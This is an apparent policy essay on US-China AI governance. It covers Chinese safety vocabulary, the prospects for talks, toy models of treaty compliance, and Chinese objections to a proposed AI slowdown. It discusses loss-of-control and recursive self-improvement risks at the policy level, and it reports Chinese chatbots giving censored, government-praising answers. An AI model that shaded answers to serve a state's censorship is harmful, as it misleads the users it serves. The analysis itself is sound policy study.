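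A body that helped draft the standards also helped write sample questions. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". Ten of the companies that signed the pledge contributed to the standards. Colville infers that the standards are probably a fair guide to the meaning of anquan in the pledge.

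He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programs and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model named some but added similar praise. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, yet its model denied that Taiwan had gone through a "democratization process".

Colville has good evidence of what a company must do to launch a chatbot in China. His inference about the pledge is weaker, because people who help write censorship rules can also worry about an AI system escaping control. The chatbot answers confirm that the censorship works, which both Clark and Sheehan can accept. To show that anquan leaves out loss of control, Colville would need evidence that Chinese officials ignore that danger in private.

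In the ChinaTalk discussion, Sheehan said that the 2025 version of the risk framework written under the Cyberspace Administration gave more space to misuse and loss of control than the 2024 original. People involved told him that these issues were on the agenda but that they didn't yet know what they thought about them. This admission is more believable because it would be useless as propaganda.

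Sheehan thinks China is governing AI the way it governed the internet. Officials first censored the internet, then used it to develop the economy, and only later dealt with its wider social effects. He dates the censorship phase for AI to 2021–2023. If he is right, the standards Colville studied belong to the oldest part of a growing system. But the Cyberspace Administration issued them in 2025, so political control remained a priority after that phase.

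The two concerns can coexist. Chan thinks Beijing still puts political and social risks first, but reports that a senior Cyberspace Administration official has warned of "extreme loss of control". The research group Concordia AI finds that regulators have shifted their attention from what AI systems can say to what they can do, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

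Fear for the regime can even lead officials to fear losing control of AI. In September 2026, China's spy chief warned that runaway AI could threaten Party rule, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that this matched private thinking inside Xi's government. The official was anonymous, but private thinking is better evidence here than published documents, because Beijing knows foreigners read them.

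### Talks without restraint

In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former American diplomat Jay Kimmel writes that either government might want to "talk but do nothing", though he does not accept the hawks' conclusion. Talks can make a country look like a responsible power, give a summit something to announce and delay binding rules.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. Drexel said American diplomats often complain that China "chronically subordinates" shared problems, such as climate change and space debris, to its rivalry with the United States.

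The Geneva meeting is consistent with the view that Chinese safety talk is strategic signaling. It ended with "no joint statement, no specific cooperation project, and no new rules framework", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Tsinghua CISS, which supports the renewed talks, concedes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for them. A government worried about a particular danger would presumably have something to propose.

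But many Americans also want talks without binding limits. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends communication and voluntary norms, and urges Washington not to sign anything enforceable. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks for what they would reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Some Chinese experts fear that joint testing would let Americans spy on Chinese labs. Wanting information without commitments is ordinary diplomacy, so it is weak evidence of whether a government also fears AI.

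People who have negotiated with Beijing are more pessimistic than people who meet Chinese experts unofficially. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in Track 2 talks or AI safety work to rate twelve topics for official talks from 1 to 5, both for importance and for the chance of meaningful progress. Both groups broadly thought the topics valuable, but the former officials rated only two as more likely than not to succeed: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

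The poll is tiny, and Kimmel recruited the participants mainly through his own contacts. The difference is still believable because the officials had dealt with people who could say no on behalf of the Chinese state, while Track 2 participants mostly meet people who cannot commit it to anything.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September offers a better test. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. If Beijing set up such a system and reported a Chinese accident that Washington did not already know about, that would be a concession. If it only asked about American accidents, the hawks would have a strong case.

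### When a self-interested signer complies

Beijing might keep to a limit even if it signed for selfish reasons. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, made this point in reply to Drexel. He said the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, though nobody would claim they had good relations.

Mixed motives are normal in arms control. McGuire notes that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. A country whose strategists hold that view can still sign a treaty that serves its interests. If China wanted to slow American labs and could do so only by limiting its own, that selfish motive would be a reason to accept a mutual limit.

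McGuire relies on this reasoning. He wants tighter chip controls to widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months, because he thinks a China that saw itself falling far behind would welcome even modest limits on American AI. Remler thinks a perceived disadvantage would make Beijing less likely to negotiate. Kimmel's nuclear comparison supports Remler, since China appears to be building toward parity in nuclear weapons before it will discuss limits. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would refuse a deal that kept it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal. All four argue from China's interests, and none of their arguments depends on Beijing being sincere.

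A simple model shows when sincerity matters. Suppose a government would gain G by secretly breaking a limit. The other side would discover this with probability p and impose a loss of L. If the government also believes that breaking the limit is dangerous in itself, it counts that danger as a further cost, D. It complies when:

p × L + D > G

Motive changes the outcome only when discovery is unlikely. With invented values of 10 for G and 40 for L, a 0.5 chance of discovery makes the expected loss 20, so even a government with no fear of AI (D = 0) complies. If the chance is only 0.1, the expected loss is 4 and that government cheats, but a worried government with a D of 8 still complies because 4 + 8 is more than 10.

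A government that sincerely fears AI may still cheat if it suspects its rival of cheating. It may decide that it has more to lose by holding back, which raises G.

R Street uses historical examples to show what can happen when violations are unlikely to be discovered. The Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons program after signing the 1972 convention banning such weapons, and the countries that complied did not expect it. R Street thinks AI has the same problem, because an honest research program looks just like one that breaks the rules.

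McGuire also says an AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify today, but he expects better American models to make Beijing fear discovery and punishment. He wants to raise both the chance of discovery (p) and the loss from punishment (L). But his pressure could also raise G, because a country that is further behind has more to gain from cheating.

How much Beijing's motives matter therefore depends on the limit. A ban on letting AI systems do AI research would be hard to check because the research could happen on a company's ordinary computers, so Washington would have to rely heavily on Beijing's fear of the result. A cap on the chips in large data centers, counted by inspectors, would depend much less on what Beijing privately believes.

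## The case that Washington is the binding constraint

China has called for global rules on AI since 2023, and American officials have repeatedly rejected them. Because an agreement needs both countries' consent, some critics conclude that the United States is the binding constraint, meaning the obstacle whose removal alone would change the outcome. If they are right, people who want mutual limits should focus more on American policy than on Beijing's sincerity.

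The argument that Washington is the binding constraint depends on two claims, that Washington has refused limits and that Beijing would accept them if Washington changed its position. The evidence for the first is strong, but there is much less evidence for the second.

### Critics of the American race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, argues that American companies are pursuing superintelligence while Chinese policy serves long-term development goals. He is a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence. With three colleagues, he has also studied how American technology companies use the idea of a race with China. One of the three draws on that work in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which gives these examples:

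- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.
- In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that a California bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have required safety tests of powerful models before release.
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the government on AI policy, and did so in support of every proposal it made.

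The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes companies using the same argument against antitrust enforcement.

Companies can profit from a true claim, and Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China believe what they say, so its evidence about China matters more than the companies' motives. The Chinese government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one large project. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true if Americans act on it.

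This is a good reason to doubt that China is sprinting toward AGI, but a weaker reason to think it would sign a limit. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that a bet on scaling wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If China is holding back because it lacks chips, it may stop doing so when it gets them. Leaders who think AGI is far away may also see little need for an agreement about it, as Chan argued.

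Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, and the entrepreneur Alvin Graylin have written that nobody can win an AI arms race. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo claims that American policy "has blocked" an international safety regime. He argues that guardrails cannot work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and that Washington has treated China as a target to slow down instead of a participant. He also fears that either country might attack the other's data centers if it believed its rival was close to AGI.

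American policy may well have made cooperation harder, but "blocked" is too strong for the events Triolo describes. Some cooperation went ahead after Washington imposed its chip controls in October 2022. Britain began a series of international meetings on AI safety the following year, and Triolo himself says they made much progress over 18 months. He also attended a closed-door meeting in Paris in February 2025 where China presented its own network of AI safety organizations.

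Robert Wright puts part of the blame on Americans who fear AI. In *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, written for his Nonzero newsletter in September 2025, he complains that even people in AI safety were saying little about international rules and repeating the need to "beat China". David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Wright that everyone he knew in the field had supported international cooperation five or ten years earlier. Then, Krueger thought, "people went to Washington and started playing insider politics." If Krueger was right, American officials had heard little demand for mutual limits from the people most worried about AI.

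### The refusal of global governance

The Trump administration has been most consistent in rejecting international bodies. In February 2025, China signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, but the United States did not. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. According to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, he also listed fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'" as dangers to progress.

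CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the United States as the only country pushing back at the UN that week, and interprets Kratsios as skeptical even of voluntary agreements. In a later statement on disarmament, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive". Axios (2025) concluded that Washington might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

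Kratsios repeated the message in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios 2026), he said that AI governance "must be local" and that international efforts were either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of national self-determination. By this reasoning, an international agreement could do very little, because any agreement with force would sacrifice sovereignty.

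His objection does not quite rule out a deal between two governments. At the UN he praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", and in New Delhi he spoke warmly of bilateral diplomacy. If Washington and Beijing each enforced a limit at home, they would need no central authority. But someone who thinks existential risk is a distraction would have little reason to want the limit.

Washington's stated goal for AI is a further obstacle. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as quoted by Lawfare. Trump's epigraph to the plan, reproduced in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, describes "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance as a matter of national security. A red line against a few dangerous capabilities could fit that goal. An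 equal limit on both countries' pace of AI development could fit it only if the limit preserved the American lead, and China would then have little reason to sign.

### September 2026

Until 2026 the administration could say that the American AI industry wasn't asking for limits. That changed when Amodei published his call for pacing and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported it. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) quotes Altman's post: "Where we will need the help of our government is for international coordination." Companies cannot negotiate with Beijing on behalf of the United States, so the coordination Altman asked for requires Washington to act.

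Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, answered within a day. He said on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He wanted solutions but said Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Three months earlier, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) had written that the government had "punted responsibility to Congress". Congress was also unwilling to lead, so it was unclear who in Washington would propose a limit.

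Trump posted the next day that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports his claim that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centers. On September 26, after his summit with Xi, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He explained, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." He put the lead at one to two years and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

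Johnson and Trump both reject a slowdown, but for different reasons. Johnson fears that China would overtake a country that slowed down, and a limit that China also kept would address that fear. Trump sees an advantage that he doesn't want to share or give up, so his objection applies to mutual limits too. His remarks therefore support the critics' case much better than Johnson's do.

Amodei argues that a lead of one to two years would allow a long pause, but Trump treats the same lead as a reason to keep going. If a short lead makes slowing down too dangerous and a long one makes it unnecessary, no lead would justify slowing down.

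Three days after the summit, Trump and a group of AI company leaders signed an accord. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it will include internal and external reviews of the technology. The accord is voluntary and covers American companies, so it includes no commitments by or to China. It does show that Trump could support some checks on AI only two weeks after saying that he was a sufficient check himself.

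### Two governments, four cases

Showing that one government refuses is not enough to make it the binding constraint. That depends on the other government too:

| | Beijing willing | Beijing unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington willing** | The two can agree | Beijing is the binding constraint |
| **Washington unwilling** | Washington is the binding constraint | Both block a deal, and changing one alone produces no agreement |

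American refusals are evidence that Washington is unwilling to agree to limits, but not that Beijing is willing. The critics need separate evidence of Beijing's willingness to conclude that Washington is the binding constraint, and for that they usually cite speeches.

The answer also depends on the kind of limit. Both governments have accepted an incident channel, so neither is blocking that. Trump has refused to limit the pace of development, and Beijing rejected the idea when American executives raised it, which suggests that both are unwilling. The critics' case is strongest on red lines. Gao Wen, the Chinese government adviser, has said he could accept restrictions on systems that rewrite their own goals, and the Trump administration has made no offer that would show whether Beijing agrees with him.

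The binding constraint can also change over time. When the Biden administration first asked to discuss AI safety, Beijing gave it what Julian Gewirtz called a "cold shoulder". If Beijing wouldn't even talk, American willingness was not the binding constraint at that point.

Willingness is also rarely a plain yes or no. Suppose that Washington would agree to a particular limit with probability w and Beijing with probability b, and that neither depends on the other. Then:

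P(agreement) = w × b

If Washington had a 0.1 chance of agreeing and Beijing 0.4, to use invented figures, the chance of an agreement would be 0.04. Persuading Washington completely would raise it to 0.4, while persuading Beijing completely would raise it only to 0.1. It would therefore make sense to work on the less willing government if both were equally easy to move. But Americans can vote and lobby in Washington and have almost no influence in Beijing, so those who want a treaty have good reason to begin at home even if China turns out to be just as unwilling.

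Refusing to sign a declaration can lower w much more than signing would raise it, because most unwilling governments would sign anyway. In the earlier example, 5% of willing governments and 15% of unwilling ones would decline to declare that they took AI risk seriously. Out of 400 willing and 600 unwilling governments, that is 20 and 90, so the probability that a government that declined is willing would be 20 / 110, or about 0.18, down from 0.40.

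This probably overstates what the American refusals at the UN show. Wright notes that Trump calls global governance in general a form of "coercion and dominance", and an administration with that view might reject a UN text on AI but be open to a deal with China. If, among governments with that view, 60% of those open to a deal and 80% of those not open to one would reject the text, the estimated probability that Washington is open to a deal falls only from 0.40 to 0.33. Trump's remarks after the summit are stronger evidence because they concerned China directly.

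### What China has asked for

Hawks have a strong reply to the claim that China keeps asking and America keeps refusing, which is that China has been asking for something else. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, spoke immediately before Kratsios at the Security Council in 2025. The requests in his speech, as they appear in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, would restrict very little:

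| Ma's request | What it would limit |
|---|---|
| A central role for the UN, with shared norms and technical standards | Nothing yet; it provides a forum |
| Help for developing countries, including 200 Chinese training programs | Nothing |
| An end to "decoupling" and technological barriers | American trade policy |
| No lethal weapons that operate without human intervention | One military use |
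| AI that remains under human control | Unclear, since he named no capability, test or inspector |

None of these requests would cap what a Chinese lab may build or how fast. The last one comes closest to a red line, and a government that was serious about it could turn it into one. But as Ma worded it, almost any government could agree to it and carry on as before. The Chinese requests that Kratsios turned down minutes later, when he rejected global governance, amounted to a forum and some principles. Earlier in the meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had backed international red lines against unacceptable AI risks, but Ma did not take up the idea.

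The critics can fairly answer that negotiations need a forum, that a government which won't join one makes limits less likely, and that Washington refused even though it would have given up little by joining. But these points about Washington don't show that Beijing would accept a cap. China's willingness to do so remains untested as long as no government offers one.

Beijing's rejection of pacing in September 2026 was not a fair test of whether China would accept limits, since the proposal came from companies rather than Washington. Within two weeks, Trump ruled out a slowdown, so a Chinese official who wanted mutual limits would have had no American commitment to cite. Still, Beijing could have asked Washington to make the proposal official, and its failure to do so counts somewhat against the view that Washington is the binding constraint.

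### Whether one government's refusal causes the other's

The formula above treats the two governments' decisions as independent, but they may not be. Each might accept a limit only if it expected the other to accept, which game theorists call an assurance problem. Both would then look unwilling, yet a credible move by one could lead the other to accept. A change in Washington's position alone could therefore be enough to make a limit acceptable to both, even if Beijing refuses today.

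A little evidence suggests that American statements affect the Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening line on global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one remark at one meeting, from someone who may have wanted an American to repeat it back home. But it is easy to believe, since Johnson uses the same argument in reverse when he tells Americans that regulation would let China pass them.

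American restraint could instead make a deal less likely, because McGuire expects China to become more willing to accept limits as it falls further behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a likely leader of the official talks according to a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report, seems closer to McGuire's view. He wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" is letting another nation set the global standard.

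Washington could learn which effect is stronger without slowing down first, by offering a red line that takes effect only when China accepts it and inspectors can check both sides. If Beijing refused, American labs would carry on as before. The main risk is that Beijing would accept and then cheat, so the offer would be safest for limits that inspectors can verify.

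## The Chinese case against slowing down

Chinese officials and commentators made their case against slowing down mostly in response to an essay in which Dario Amodei called for China to join a worldwide slowdown and for Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips. A Chinese critic might object to either proposal. If the chip controls are the problem, Washington could make more progress by offering a limit without them, but lifting the controls would not be enough if Beijing objects to slowing down at all.

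### What Amodei asked for

Under Amodei's September plan, outside evaluators would work inside each AI company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He writes that these steps need not come strictly in that order. He thinks even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but he isn't asking anyone to stop training models.

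China is both a partner and a rival in this plan. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* report what he asked of American policy:

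- Sell China no powerful AI chips and no equipment for making them.
- Crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China.
- Prevent unauthorized distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a more advanced one.

People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's CEO as expecting his measures to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so a larger lead would give American companies more time for safety work. From Beijing's perspective, American companies would choose to slow down and still stay ahead, while American policy forced Chinese companies to slow down.

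Anthropic had set out similar terms earlier in 2026, when it urged democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". Amodei did not soften them after the Chinese criticism. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, describes the third step as pursuing coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote, Amodei praises the White House for setting up an incident hotline with Beijing.

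### The answer from Beijing

Global Times, a state-run tabloid that belongs to the Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, replied within a day. Its September 13 editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026), the editorial accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" China's AI development and negotiate a slowdown only after the gap had widened. It objected to the chip restrictions, the campaign against distillation and tighter security against the theft of model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model.

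The editorial is largely right about these measures, since Amodei openly wanted to widen the gap. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes its claim that he meant to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". That goes too far, because his third step depends on Chinese cooperation. But his second step has democratic countries agree on standards among themselves. If they did that first, Beijing would be joining a system whose rules others had written.

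The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control" in AI development worldwide. Global Times thus treated loss of control as a real danger even while attacking Amodei. The argument also serves China's interest in obtaining chips.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, posted an essay on social media that same Sunday. KPBS quotes his warning that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". He cited the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology and feared that foreigners could now find software vulnerabilities on a large scale and attack critical infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026)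 reports that he called for China to speed up work on a system to manage AI security risks.

The Los Angeles Times took the spy chief's September warning to be about runaway AI, but the passages KPBS quotes are about enemies using the technology. Someone with that fear might want China to catch up quickly to defend itself. Neither KPBS nor ABC News reports him taking a position on a slowdown. A minister's essay that appeared a day after Amodei's was probably not a response to it.

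Asked about Amodei's essay on Monday, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, presents this as China's response to the "slow down" narrative. But Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace, and his call for "open and inclusive development" of AI is compatible with either position.

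Commentators were blunter. Xiang Ligang, who writes about telecoms and technology policy, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies gain political importance and higher valuations by making AI sound more dangerous than it is. Liu still wanted people to take the long-term risks seriously.

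Xiao is right that Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. That commercial motive would explain the measures against distillation quite well, but it is a weaker explanation for Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which gives Anthropic no obvious advantage over a Chinese rival.

Qi makes the broadest version of the containment argument, claiming that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate share the aim of holding China back. There is some truth in this. NDTV also observes that Trump and Amodei, who disagree about slowing down, agree that China must not catch up. But if an American offer to slow down and an American refusal both count as containment, it is hard to see how Washington could disprove the charge.

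Ma Jihua, a telecom expert whom Qi quotes, made the more easily checked claim that no company would really slow down, because "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Amodei and Altman have since said that their companies slowed internal development, and Altman said this put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. These are the executives' own accounts, but embedded evaluators could confirm or refute them.

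### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese advisers discussed whether to slow AI development at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore organized the forum, according to *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The report covers the opening speeches but not the argument about slowing down. Free Press Journal and the Russian-language sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* both base their accounts of that argument on the South China Morning Post, so neither independently confirms the other.

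Much of the discussion was about recursive self-improvement. While discussing it, Gao Wen, the government adviser who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said "Development is paramount" but made an exception for systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. In sia.ru's fuller version of his remarks, he added that China should not restrict AI development merely because of one concern or another. He wanted regulators to concentrate on making systems reliable and trustworthy.

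Gong Ke, the head of the state-linked strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He described AI as an engineering system people had built, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. He wanted mandatory incident reporting, and he wanted Washington and Beijing to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report.

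Xue Lan, the State Council adviser and dean of the Tsinghua institute where Xiao Qian works, moderated the session. He warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

None of these men can commit the government. But Gao's refusal is more informative to outsiders than a warm statement about safety would have been, because someone trying to impress foreigners worried about AI would not say "Development is paramount". However, it was a very safe thing to say in China.

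### The reasoning behind the objections

Gao's slogan fits a widespread Chinese view that the country has a right to develop AI and that American restrictions violate it. Global Times writes of China's "legitimate development". *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi complained in July about the "overstretching" of national security concerns. China's main plan for AI is to spread it through the economy, so a delay would reduce growth even if no other country were ahead, and an equal limit on China and the United States would not resolve this objection.

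*China's AI Strategy*, written by Di Dongsheng in September 2025, gives a different reason to keep going. Di is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often exchanges views with officials at the economic planning commission and the Foreign Ministry. He compared Americans working on AI to Daoists seeking immortality, because they expect general-purpose models to have a sudden moment of enlightenment and become godlike. He thought China was sensibly building specialized systems that bring practical returns. He expected the American AI boom to end like the dot-com bubble, and wanted Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary.

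A cap on training the largest models might do fairly little harm to Di's strategy, because it relies on cheap AI that many countries use. But someone who thinks the singularity is a quasi-religious hope has no reason to accept even a small setback to prevent it. Di does worry about AI, mainly that it will cause unemployment and deepen inequality, but slowing the most advanced labs would not necessarily help with either.

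Lee Kai-Fu, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, also doubted in November 2025 that AI would take off suddenly. In The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI*, he says the previous year's progress showed "no giant-step function", and that when one company makes a breakthrough, others quickly catch up. If he is right, there is no decisive breakthrough to race towards and less need to agree on a slowdown.

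Amodei would reply that this changed in 2026. He thinks AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The Hong Kong panelists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement. That makes it harder for Chinese opponents of a slowdown to argue that the problem is far away. Gao and Gong can still argue that engineers and regulators will be able to manage it, but that separate claim needs its own evidence.

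Gong's comparison with aviation is only partly reassuring. Max Tegmark uses the same comparison to argue for restrictions. Aviation regulators hold back a new aircraft until it passes their tests, so Gong's example supports delaying particular systems, though not slowing the whole industry. Engineers also understand well how aircraft fail, whereas AI developers, if Xue is right, may not even know what their next model will be able to do.

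Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua's Centre for International Security and Strategy, is more open to cooperation than Di but distrusts the American terms. Ten months before Amodei's essay, he said it was hard to imagine Beijing cooperating closely with Washington on AI governance while Washington restricted China's access to hardware: "Logically, that just doesn't make sense." He still saw common ground on military AI and global problems. His colleague Zhang Tuosheng wanted official talks to resume as soon as possible.

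Sun's remark shows that some Chinese experts objected to combining cooperation with chip controls well before Global Times had to respond to Amodei. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same problem in September 2026, asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Even so, Beijing agreed that month to official talks and an incident channel while Washington kept its controls on the most advanced chips, so the controls don't prevent all cooperation. But a slowdown would require the close cooperation that Sun had in mind.

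### A slowdown, or a slowdown with containment?

The objections are not all objections to the same thing.

| Speaker | Objection | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" | Unclear, since he did not mention pace |
| Global Times editorial | The measures on chips, distillation and model theft | Containment |
| Xiang Ligang | Amodei asks for cooperation while widening the American lead | Containment |
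| Sun Chenghao, in 2025 | Close cooperation makes no sense under hardware restrictions | Containment |
| Ma Jihua | Companies that are ahead want only others to slow down | A one-sided slowdown |
| Gao Wen | One concern or another does not justify restricting development | A slowdown as such |
| Gong Ke | Evidence and market forces should set the pace | A slowdown as such, unless evidence supports it |

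State media attacked the containment half of Amodei's proposal, and the Foreign Ministry attacked its tone. Neither had to say whether China would accept the other half, a slowdown. The tone may matter too. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being labeled a "grave danger". Still, none of the people in the table asked for a slowdown without chip controls.

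Gao and Gong did address the pace of development, and their reasons would apply equally to an offer without chip controls. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) provides similar evidence. It reported in July, before Amodei's essay, that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had just asked the American government to help pace the industry, but their petition did not require an answer from Beijing.

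Each reading is therefore right about some of the speakers. Removing the chip controls would take away Global Times's best argument and meet Sun's condition, but Gao would still want a reason to put a general limit on development.

### How far Gao's exception goes

Gao's exception resembles a red line. It also overlaps with Amodei's November principles, which include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But an AI system could design its successor without rewriting its own goals, so Gao's wording might permit what Amodei wants to slow down. The phrase "design limits" is even vaguer. To turn the exception into a rule, negotiators would have to name a capability and agree on a test for it.

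Xue's warning makes such a rule difficult to follow without some control over pace. Suppose that a dangerous capability could be measured on a single scale, and that the red line is at L. A test may understate the capability by up to e, and the capability may grow by up to g before the next test. A company that wants to be sure of not crossing the line can continue training only while:

measured capability ≤ L − e − g

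With invented values of 100 for L, 10 for e and 15 for g, the company must stop when a test result exceeds 75. If it slowed down enough to reduce g to 5, it could safely continue up to 85. A lab that improves its models quickly has to stop further from the line, or risk crossing it between tests.

Real capabilities can't be measured on a single scale, but the same problem arises with any red line that developers can't predict they are about to cross. Someone who accepted both Gao's exception and Xue's warning would need to limit how much a model improves between tests. Gao might prefer to test more often, which would also reduce g and need not slow development much if the tests were quick. But if the tests took weeks, training would have to wait for the results, so the rule would slow development in practice.

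## What China's leaders have said about AI risk

An adviser such as Gao Wen can say that development comes first, but only the Party's leaders can make that policy or change it. Three of them have spoken in public about the dangers of AI: Xi Jinping, Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. These are their main statements since 2023, along with one decision by the Party leadership:

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Main audience | Key words |
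|---|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2023 | Xi, Global AI Governance Initiative | Foreign governments | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下: "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Chinese officials | "oversight systems to ensure the safety [anquan, 安全] of artificial intelligence" |
| January 21, 2025 | Ding, answering a question at Davos | Foreign business and political leaders | "Disorderly competition" as a "gray rhino" |
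| April 25, 2025 | Xi, Politburo study session | Party leaders | 前所未遇风险挑战: "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| July 26, 2025 | Li, World AI Conference, Shanghai | Foreign and Chinese delegates | "Joint governance" |
| June 2026 | Li, "Summer Davos", Dalian | Business leaders, many of them foreign | "Losing control of technology" |
| July 17, 2026 | Xi, World AI Conference, Shanghai | Foreign governments and the Chinese public | 防范失控: "forestall loss of control" |
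| November 19, 2026 | Xi to Trump, Shenzhen | The American president | Keep AI "under human control" |

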